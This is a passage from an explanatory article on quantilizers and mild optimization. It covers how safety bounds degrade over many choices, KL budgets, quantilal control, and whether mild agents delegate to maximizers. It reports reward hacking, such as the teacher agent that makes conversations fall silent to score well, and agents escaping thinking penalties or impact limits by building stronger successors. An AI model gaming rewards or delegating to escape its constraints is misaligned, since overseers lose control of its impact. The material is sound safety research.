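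Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. Under γ this happens 1 time in 64. With separate draws it happens every time, so the expected harm is 64 times that of γ. With a joint draw it happens 1 time in 8, which is 8 times as often as under γ and the maximum the 1/q bound allows.

The factors multiply because each draw can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. After m choices, a particular sequence of actions can be up to

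(1/q)^m

times as likely. For q = 0.1 and ten choices, that is a factor of 10 billion. Even q = 0.5, which keeps the whole better half of γ, allows a factor of 1,024 after ten choices and about a million after 20.

### When does the factor stay at 1/q?

Separate draws are much safer when the hidden cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its choices. Suppose the car painter paints one car a day, and the only hidden cost is cleaning up that day's spills. Its expected cost each day is at most 1/q times that of people who follow γ, so its expected total over many days is also at most 1/q times theirs. If people cause $2 of damage a day, they cause $200 in 100 days, and a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $2,000 on average.

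Disasters that a single action can cause also meet this condition, because the number of disasters is a sum over the choices. If one in a million of the actions people choose is disastrous, people have about a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster in 1,000 choices, and a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 percent chance. Both risks grow with the number of choices, but the quantilizer's risk is never more than ten times the risk from people.

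The choices also have to be independent, meaning that earlier choices don't affect what later ones lead to. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions. People turn left or right equally often at each, and U is slightly higher for turning right. A 0.5-quantilizer that draws separately at each junction always turns right. If ten right turns lead into a crowded pedestrian street, the robot ends up there on every trip, but people do on only one trip in 1,024. All the harm happens on that street, so adding it up is simple, but the robot's average harm per trip is 1,024 times that of people, instead of at most twice.

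Taylor gives an example in which each choice looks harmless by itself and the harm lies entirely in the pattern. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the file as a program once it has a million digits. If the AI's trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the other computer will run it. Each of those trades has a probability of one half under γ, so someone who assumed that harm adds up trade by trade would conclude that this agent was at most twice as harmful as flipping coins.

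An agent that quantilizes each trade for profit wouldn't produce that program, except by a very unlikely coincidence. The problem is that an agent that did produce it would be acceptable under the additive assumption. Taylor thought that quantilizing each choice separately was usually not dangerous, and asked whether some weaker assumption about costs would allow it while ruling out the program.

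Some cases fall between the two extremes. If the choices are independent and each source of harm depends on at most j of them, separate draws multiply the expected hidden cost by at most (1/q)^j. Two solvents might be harmless alone and toxic when mixed, so a painter that picks each one with q = 0.1 could make the toxic mixture up to 100 times as often as people do. That is manageable if people almost never make it. The bound doesn't help with the share-trading program, where the harm depends on nearly all of the trades.

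### Side effects that add up to a catastrophe

A catastrophe threshold on accumulated side effects also violates the additive condition, because the harm from each action depends on the actions before it. The first litre of solvent that a painter pours into a pond may do no damage, while the hundredth kills the fish.

For example, suppose an agent makes ten choices. Under γ, the side effects of each choice are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and U equals the side effects. A disaster happens if the total reaches 9. The chance of this under γ is 1/10!, or about 3 in 10 million, because the total has to be within 1 of its maximum of 10.

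If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each action separately, every step produces side effects of at least 0.9, so the total over ten steps is always at least 9. If it instead ranks whole sequences of actions by their total side effects and picks at random from the top tenth, the chance of disaster is about 3 in a million, ten times the chance under the base distribution γ.

| Agent | Average total | Chance that the total reaches 9 |
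|---|---|---|
| Follows γ | 5.0 | 3 in 10 million |
| Draws each step with q = 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.03% |
| Draws each step with q = 0.3 | 8.5 | 3.4% |
| Draws each step with q = 0.2 | 9.0 | 50% |
| Draws each step with q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 100% |
| Draws whole sequences with q = 0.1 | 6.6 | 3 in a million |

Even the agent with q = 0.5, which avoids only the lower half of γ at each step, is about 1,000 times as likely as γ to cause a disaster. No single choice can have side effects above 1, so a limit on each choice's side effects would have to be very tight to prevent this.

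For a single choice, a quantilizer usually stays well below the limit if plans near it are rare under γ. Part of that protection comes from the random draw, because the agent sometimes picks a plan with much smaller side effects. Over many choices, the high and low draws average out, so the total becomes predictable. In the earlier exponential example, where the limit on each choice was 5, side effects averaged 0.97 per choice when following γ and 3.06 with the 0.1-quantilizer. After 100 choices, the totals are about 97 and 306, usually give or take 20. If catastrophe begins at a total of 200, following γ leads to catastrophe in fewer than one in a trillion runs, while the quantilizer leads to it in almost every run.

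### Quantilizing over whole plans

The designer can restore the 1/q bound by having the agent draw once for the entire run. The agent draws a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the world reacts to what it does. It ranks the policies in γ by the total U it expects from each, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. No run of events becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the bound covers side effects that depend on thresholds or patterns as well as those that simply add up.

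This protection reduces capability a lot. An agent that draws separately at each of ten steps needs a q of about 0.79 per step to keep the overall factor at 10. It then discards only the worst 21 percent of actions at each step, and its average total in the ten-step example is 6.0. The joint draw averages 6.6 with the same factor because it can include a mediocre step in a sequence that is otherwise very good. Both averages are much closer to γ's 5.0 than to the maximizer's 10.

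The advantage over γ shrinks further in longer runs. A joint draw with q = 0.1 spreads 3.3 bits of selection over every choice in the run. Over 1,000 steps like those in the example, following γ gives an average total of 500, and the joint draw raises it to about 516. If an agent instead draws separately for each of 5 million tokens and has to keep the overall factor at 10, it can discard only about one part in 2 million of the base probability at each token.

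A joint draw gains more when the difference between good and bad runs persists throughout the run. If γ includes the work of many painters, some much more skilled than others, the top tenth of runs will mostly come from skilled painters, and the gain will last however many cars the agent paints.

But lasting differences between people can also make disasters common. Suppose each person in the ten-step example had the same level of side effects at all ten steps. One run in ten under γ would then reach a total of 9, and a 0.1-quantilizer would choose one of those runs every time. A designer who modelled each step separately would put γ's risk at only 3 in 10 million. To check γ, the designer therefore needs demonstrations of whole runs.

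The agent also has to follow the policy it drew. Suppose it makes a new draw after every step, ranking all the ways to finish the run but taking only the first action of the one it draws. Its average total in the ten-step example then rises from 6.6 to about 7.5, because each new draw uses the allowed factor of 10 again. The same thing happens if the agent starts a new run every morning and harm accumulates from day to day, or if a thousand copies run and their side effects end up in the same pond.

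Finding a good policy can take a lot of computation. When q is fairly large, the agent can draw complete runs from γ in a simulation, score them and pick one of the best. But to average a total of 9 in the ten-step example, q would have to be about 7 in 10 million, so the agent would need to draw around 1.4 million runs to find one in that top fraction. Its simulation would also have to predict the whole run accurately, because the agent can't rerun the real world.

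One suggested response to Taylor's proof is to protect only against harms that a learning system can represent. A designer could train two networks together, one to choose actions and the other to find cost functions that are low under γ but high for the first network's choices. This would be practical to test, but the guarantee wouldn't cover any harm too complicated for the second network to learn.

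### Limiting time spent in each state

LessWrong's page on quantilization lists two April 2018 posts by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist. She developed "quantilal control" for Markov decision processes, the standard model of a world whose state changes depending partly on the agent's actions.

In her version, each state has a visible reward and may also have a hidden penalty. The designer knows only that people who follow γ incur an average penalty of at most k. As in the game with a single choice, an adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose frequency the agent has raised the most. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore

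average reward − k × (largest ratio),

where the ratio for each state is the agent's share of time there divided by the share under γ. If the designer discounts the future, early steps count for more in both shares. Suppose k is 0.05, and the state with the largest ratio is a narrow street where people spend 1 percent of their time and the agent spends 8 percent. The guarantee is then the agent's average reward minus 0.4.

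This deals with the delivery robot case, because the ratio depends on how often the robot ends up in the pedestrian street, not on how harmless each turn looks. A robot that reached the street on every trip would have a ratio of 1,024 there and a very poor guarantee.

Kosoy also shows that an agent can compute a quantilal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The main method is linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. If the weight on rewards shrinks by the same factor at each step, the agent can base its choice on the current state alone. It may have to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do.

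The efficiency depends on the number of states. Hidden penalties attach to states, so accumulated side effects count only if the state includes a running total. In the ten-step example, we could record the step number and the total to the nearest hundredth, which gives roughly 10,000 states. A computer can handle this easily, and a largest ratio of 10 would keep the chance of disaster at about 3 in a million. For the share trader, the state would have to record every past trade, so there could be up to 2^1,000,000 states. The designer also has to know which totals to record, so the state will leave out any side effect nobody thought to measure.

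Kosoy left for future work the cases where the agent doesn't know its environment in advance or can't observe it fully. Real tasks usually have both problems.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a related idea with trained agents. It penalizes the difference between the states and actions an agent visits over time and those of a base policy. Developers of language models usually penalize only differences in the choice of action, which can miss a change that is small at every step but leads the agent to new states. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of the cars, and the true goal is a short total commute. Higher speeds and shorter commutes go together in ordinary driving, but they stop going together when an agent optimizes speed.

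Their other tests involved pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. In each environment, agents with a penalty on visited states did better on the true goal than agents with a penalty on actions. In some, it was hard to tune the action penalty to prevent exploitation of the proxy while still allowing real improvement. These results suggest that designers should measure departures from γ over the whole run, even when they can't compute a quantilal policy.

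The penalty they recommend uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the agent's average ratio minus 1. The ratio for each state and action is again the agent's frequency divided by the base policy's. This penalty is stricter than the KL divergence but less strict than a cap on the largest ratio. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9. An agent limited only to a chi-squared divergence of 9 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 0.3 percent. The quantilizer could raise it to only 0.001 percent, while an agent with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer could raise it to about 20 percent. Guarding against rare disasters therefore still requires a cap on the largest ratio.

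An agent that keeps learning while it works also goes through many small changes, since each new experience can shift its behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a way to screen these experiences without a trusted base policy. When something unexpected happens, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both by its current estimates of what is valuable, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

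In one of their small simulated worlds, the agent is meant to push a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives it 5 points each time it steps there. An ordinary learner stepped on the cell repeatedly and pushed the box down. The screened agent rejected those experiences and kept pushing the box up. In four such worlds and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It needed a starting set of experiences in which no reward flaw was exploited, so that its first estimates would be sound.

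The guarantee covers one experience at a time. If the agent's estimates are within ε of the truth, accepting an experience lowers the predicted true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This bound doesn't prevent small losses from adding up over thousands of experiences. The agent also skips the check when a reward is close to what it predicted, so side effects that build up without changing the reward would never trigger the check.

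### KL budgets over long runs

A limit on KL divergence can apply to each choice or to the whole run. Suppose people step left or right with equal probability, and an agent steps left 60 percent of the time. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per step, which adds up to about 20 nats after 1,000 steps. By then the agent is on average 200 steps to the left of where it started. People get that far left less than once in a billion runs.

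The same growth appears in a bound for language models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) analyses a method that adjusts the probability of each token by a reward model's estimate as the model writes. The total divergence from the base model is at most

m × B/β,

where m is the number of tokens, B is a bound on the reward estimates and β sets how strongly the method resists departing from the base model. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 2 nats for one token and 2,000 nats for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The true divergence may be much smaller, but the bound gives less and less assurance as answers get longer.

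Cohen and colleagues limited the total divergence instead. In their experiment with Mixtral, the agent writes the teacher's side of a conversation and the base model writes the student's. The reward is a separate model's score for how positive each student reply sounds. They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a good weight. Once the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could never exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

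The agent with 20 nats used much of its budget early on to start saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation of empty lines fits many replies into its 256 tokens. Once both sides were silent, the base model was also likely to continue the silence, so staying silent used almost none of the agent's budget. The agent with 10 nats used nearly all of its budget the same way, with moderate success.

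An agent with a total budget therefore doesn't have to spread its departures evenly, and can use the budget on one unlikely change in behaviour that then sustains itself. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model would do once in about 22,000 runs, and 20 nats lets it always do something the base model would do once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged from real people by more than 10 nats, even when it diverged from the model of them by less.

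Longer conversations didn't help, even though they lower the divergence per token when the total budget is fixed. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the change. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. A language model that compared the conversations preferred the unoptimized teacher to the 20-nat agent about 89 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent about 85 percent.

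A quantilizer that makes one draw for the whole conversation could also fall silent at the start, but at most 1/q times as often as the base model does. With q = 0.1, a behavior that appears in one out of 22,000 base-model conversations would appear in at most one out of 2,200 of the quantilizer's.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, and its guarantee also covers long runs. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given total KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the real person. The imitator asks for help less often over time, and the cubes of its probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total, even over an infinite run. This still allows many requests, since a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t meets the condition but leads to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

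### A running impact budget

The most direct defence against accumulated side effects is to limit their total. The designer gives the agent an allowance for the whole run, subtracts the measured side effects of each action, and rules out any action whose side effects would exceed what remains. If the measure is accurate and the allowance is below the catastrophe threshold, the total never reaches the threshold, whatever q is.

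But this brings back a limit, which the agent tends to approach. Suppose the allowance in the ten-step example is 8, and the agent draws separately at each step with q = 0.1. Each of the first eight steps produces side effects between 0.9 and 1, which leaves about 0.4 of the allowance. At the ninth and tenth steps, the agent draws from the top tenth of what is still allowed, so each step uses at least 90 percent of the remainder. The total always ends within 0.01 of the limit. If catastrophe actually begins at 7.9, this agent causes one every time, while people under the same allowance would do so less than once in 2,000 runs.

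Dividing the allowance evenly leaves more room. If each of the ten steps has its own limit of 0.8, the agent produces side effects between 0.72 and 0.8 each time. Its total averages 7.6 and reaches 7.9 only about 3 times in a million. This margin comes from averaging random draws, so it protects only against small mistakes. If the threshold for catastrophe is 7.5, the agent causes a catastrophe about 91 percent of the time. An even division is also inconvenient for real work, where one step may need a large share of the allowance and the next none.

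A joint draw gives better protection under a running budget. If the designer removes every sequence with a total above 8 and the agent draws from the top tenth of the rest, the total reaches 7.9 in about 0.2 percent of runs. The total still averages about 6.6, so the agent gives up nearly a fifth of the utility it would get by using the whole allowance. The agent also has to plan all ten steps in advance and keep to the plan.

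## Can a mild optimizer build or become a stronger one?

A joint draw limits the side effects that build up over a run, but the chosen plan may delegate the work to a stronger optimizer. Suppose the car painter draws a plan to write a program that finds the painting plan with the highest U within the impact limit, and then to carry out whatever plan the program returns. The program returns the road closure, which has an impact of 98 out of 100. The painter made only one mild choice, but the result is the same as if it had been a maximizer.

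Hiring a helper that maximizes U would have the same effect, as would changing the painter's own code to pick the top-ranked plan instead of drawing one at random. *Embedded Agency* treats building a successor and changing oneself as much the same problem, because an agent's future self is another part of the world it acts on.

Whether the impact limit applies to the successor depends on what the impact measure counts. If it counts everything that follows from a plan, the successor has to stay within the limit but will tend to go right up to it. If it counts only what the original agent does directly, the successor has no limit.

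### Why satisficers may not stay mild

A way of deciding is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it has reason to keep using it. Arbital distinguishes this from reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent finds its current way of deciding acceptable. A maximizer is usually stable, because switching to a method that maximizes U less well would lower expected U. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target. It is consistent because remaining a satisficer may meet the target, but it is not stable because becoming a maximizer may meet it too.

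Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). In general,

E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

A maximizer can usually expect at least as much U as a satisficer, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. The main exception is when others punish an agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets its target, it could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This may be the simpler option for an agent that can easily rewrite itself.

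The inequality shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the title of Armstrong's post. But a reply to the post gives a case where the satisficer does have a reason to become one. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to enter a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. She would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. To raise it to 9 and meet her target, she has to become a maximizer before the toss, because she would then hold out for 10.

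A satisficer that chose one strategy for the whole game could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would still often behave like a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, the agent can choose among them by its own rule, so it would behave like a maximizer only when the target was hard to reach.

Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that must keep its expected U above the target after reaching it. At that point, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off, because no new information could then lower its estimate.

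A designer could instead forbid the satisficer from building or becoming a maximizer, but it is hard to specify what the ban covers. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which forces one part of the world towards a particular state, so building one might count as adding optimization. If it doesn't, an agent could add a lot of optimization without ever building a complete agent.

### Why a quantilizer might not delegate

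According to MIRI, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. The 1/q bound applies to building a maximizer, as it does to any other plan. If 1 in 100,000 of the plans people choose involves building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one each time it chooses. A satisficer that starts its search from the highest U might build one every time.

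Armstrong's inequality suggests that plans involving a maximizer will rank near the top, so the quantilizer will probably choose them about as often as the bound allows. The table uses the earlier exponential example, where U equals the side effects and the limit is 5, and assumes that every plan that delegates to a maximizer ends with side effects of 5.

| Share of γ that delegates to a maximizer | Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer delegates | Chance of landing in the last half unit |
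|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% |

Even rare delegation matters in a long run, because a maximizer may keep working after the agent that built it has finished. If the base probability of building a maximizer is one in 100,000 per choice, a 0.1-quantilizer has about a 63 percent chance of building at least one in 10,000 choices, compared with about 10 percent for people.

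Arbital describes a version of the quantilizer that compares outcomes instead of actions. The agent estimates how likely each outcome would be if it did nothing, then aims for the top fraction of outcomes without narrowing them any further. Building a maximizer would break this rule, even if people did it all the time, because a maximizer would steer the world towards a few outcomes that were very unlikely before. The agent therefore has a reason not to build one. But if good long-run outcomes are also very unlikely when the agent does nothing, it will tend not to reach them either.

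### Would it pass its method on?

An ordinary quantilizer has no reason to build another quantilizer, because it ranks plans by U and building one does not in itself raise a plan's rank. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that quantilization is unlikely to "tile", meaning that a quantilizer is unlikely to pass on its way of making decisions to its successors.

For example, suppose 1 percent of the plans in γ build a maximizer, and these plans achieve a higher U than all the others. A 0.01-quantilizer then always builds a maximizer, and a 0.1-quantilizer builds one 10 percent of the time. The bound keeps maximizers rare only if the plans that build them are rare enough in γ.

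Arbital suggests that building a helper could count as mild if the helper is as mild as the agent. This works if the agent carries out the one plan the helper gives it. But if the agent asks a quantilizing helper for several plans and keeps the best, this weakens the bound, just as rerunning a quantilizer does.

The protection also fails if people routinely delegate to powerful optimizers. In MIRI's summary, the quantilizer avoids delegating when delegation is "bizarre" under γ. Such delegation could reasonably be called bizarre for most human work in 2015, but many people now give tasks such as programming to AI agents. If at least a tenth of the plans in γ delegate this way and they rank highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will delegate every time.

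Today's AI agents aren't ideal maximizers, so copying these people may be fairly safe for now. But as the agents improve, the same request can lead to much stronger optimization, so the expected harm of following γ can rise even if people behave as before. A designer could use demonstrations from before AI agents were common, or remove the plans that delegate. Either choice could greatly reduce capability, and removing the plans requires a way to recognize delegation.

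### Does a bound on errors cover successors?

Jeremy Gillen, who proposed setting q from the proxy's reliability, argues that a quantilizer is safe from this problem if the designer has a valid bound on the average error in U. Suppose U and true utility both run from 0 to 1, and the average error under γ is at most 0.001. A policy that builds a harmful optimizer might have a U of 1 and a true utility of 0, which is an error of 1. Such policies can make up at most 0.1 percent of γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer that draws one policy at the start and follows it will choose one of them at most 1 percent of the time. The designer doesn't need to define or recognize a successor for this limit to hold.

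This argument is sound, but it relies on a bound that is hard to establish, as Gillen acknowledges. A simple distribution over policies won't clearly separate those that create optimizers from the rest, so he expects policies that create optimizers to dominate the top of the ranking. If γ imitates people, it may exclude rewriting one's own decision rule, because people can't do that in the way software can, but it could still include building a new agent.

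Testing the bound is also risky, because a single failure could release the kind of optimizer that the test was meant to rule out. To estimate how safe γ is, a designer might have to run policies from it many times, including the most dangerous ones. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing that harmful successors make up less than 0.1 percent of γ would take about 3,000 runs without producing one.

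As a remedy, Gillen suggests drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar policies and situations. When a plan crosses a boundary, the agent lowers its worst-case estimate of the plan's utility, which would give it a reason not to build an optimizer that leads to unfamiliar situations. The agent would also have an incentive to stop people from taking the world into unfamiliar situations, a disadvantage Gillen thinks may be unavoidable.

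### Recursive quantilization

Demski has also studied a system designed to have quantilizers choose their successors. He proposed this system, recursive quantilization, in 2018 for cases where the designer doesn't know which base distribution is safe. An agent could learn a safe distribution, but learning is itself a search that can optimize too strongly. Demski proposed quantilizing that search too, which requires another safe distribution, and so on.

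His later post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, describes a process for choosing among question-answering systems:

1. People provide an initial distribution over these systems and a rule for scoring them.
2. A quantilizer draws systems from the top fraction.
3. One of these systems proposes a safer distribution, and another, drawn independently, proposes a better scoring rule.
4. A quantilizer uses both proposals to draw new systems, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing.

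No system scores itself, so one system can catch another's mistakes. The post doesn't prove that this would work, and much of its value is in the problems it identifies.

Each round can raise the risk of catastrophe by a factor of up to 1/q. If the initial distribution has a one-in-a-million risk and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer limits the risk.

Demski suggests that later rounds might be safer because the systems get better at recognizing catastrophes. If the risk were one in 100,000 in the first round and halved each round after, the total would stay below one in 50,000. But he has no argument that the risk would fall fast enough. The systems from earlier rounds would also have to estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could ruin every later round.

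Random draws can also make the systems' values drift. A poor scoring rule selects a poor system, which may then propose the scoring rule for the next round. Demski also expects many possible systems to have consistent values that are nothing like the ones people intended. If these are more common than good systems, any q small enough to find a good one gives no useful bound.

A possible fix is to start from a good system and sample only small changes to it. Catastrophic changes then need to be rare only among systems close to the original. But a system that differs in just one answer might recommend a scoring rule that reverses its values in the next round. These problems led Demski to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

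### Making an agent pay for its thinking

A maximizer can behave mildly without a special decision rule if its utility function penalizes the computation it uses to find a plan. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) considers such an agent, which stops searching when the expected improvement is worth less than the penalty for searching further.

Her toy model has the agent draw plans one at a time, at a cost of c each. Suppose each plan's U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best plan so far has a U of x. The next draw beats it with probability 1 − x, by (1 − x)/2 on average, so the expected gain is (1 − x)²/2. The agent should stop when this is less than c, which happens when

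x > 1 − √(2c).

With a thinking cost of c = 0.005, the agent takes the first plan it draws with U above 0.9. This makes it equivalent to a 0.1-quantilizer, since drawing plans from γ until one meets a target is the same as quantilizing. The agent is still maximizing its full utility function, which includes the cost of thinking, so Kinniment suggests that its mildness might be reflectively stable by default.

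The penalty for thinking also determines how close the agent gets to the impact limit. In the exponential example, a penalty of about 0.081 per draw makes the agent equivalent to a 0.1-quantilizer. If the penalty falls to about 0.0039, the agent is equivalent to a 0.01-quantilizer and lands within half a unit of the limit 44 percent of the time.

Stability depends on the penalty counting all the thinking done for the agent. If it covers only the agent's own computation, the agent has a reason to build a helper whose thinking isn't penalized. Kinniment thinks it would be very hard to specify a penalty that covers helpers and successors but not all future human thinking. Still, even a flawed penalty might offer some protection, because an agent that takes the first good enough plan is unlikely to delegate if many good enough plans don't involve delegation.

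For example, suppose c = 0.005 and one plan in 1,000 escapes the penalty by delegating. If all these plans have a U above 0.9, the agent has a 1 percent chance of choosing one each time. The chance that it has escaped is about 63 percent after 100 choices and more than 99 percent after 500. Kinniment points out that if the chance per step stays constant, escape eventually becomes certain.

A partial escape can also make a full one more likely. If the agent delegates some of its thinking and its cost per draw falls to 0.00005, it will accept only plans with a U above 0.99. If the remaining ways to delegate all score that highly and still make up one in 1,000 of all plans, the chance of picking one rises to 10 percent per choice. Kinniment warns that this feedback could suddenly turn a mild agent into a maximizer.
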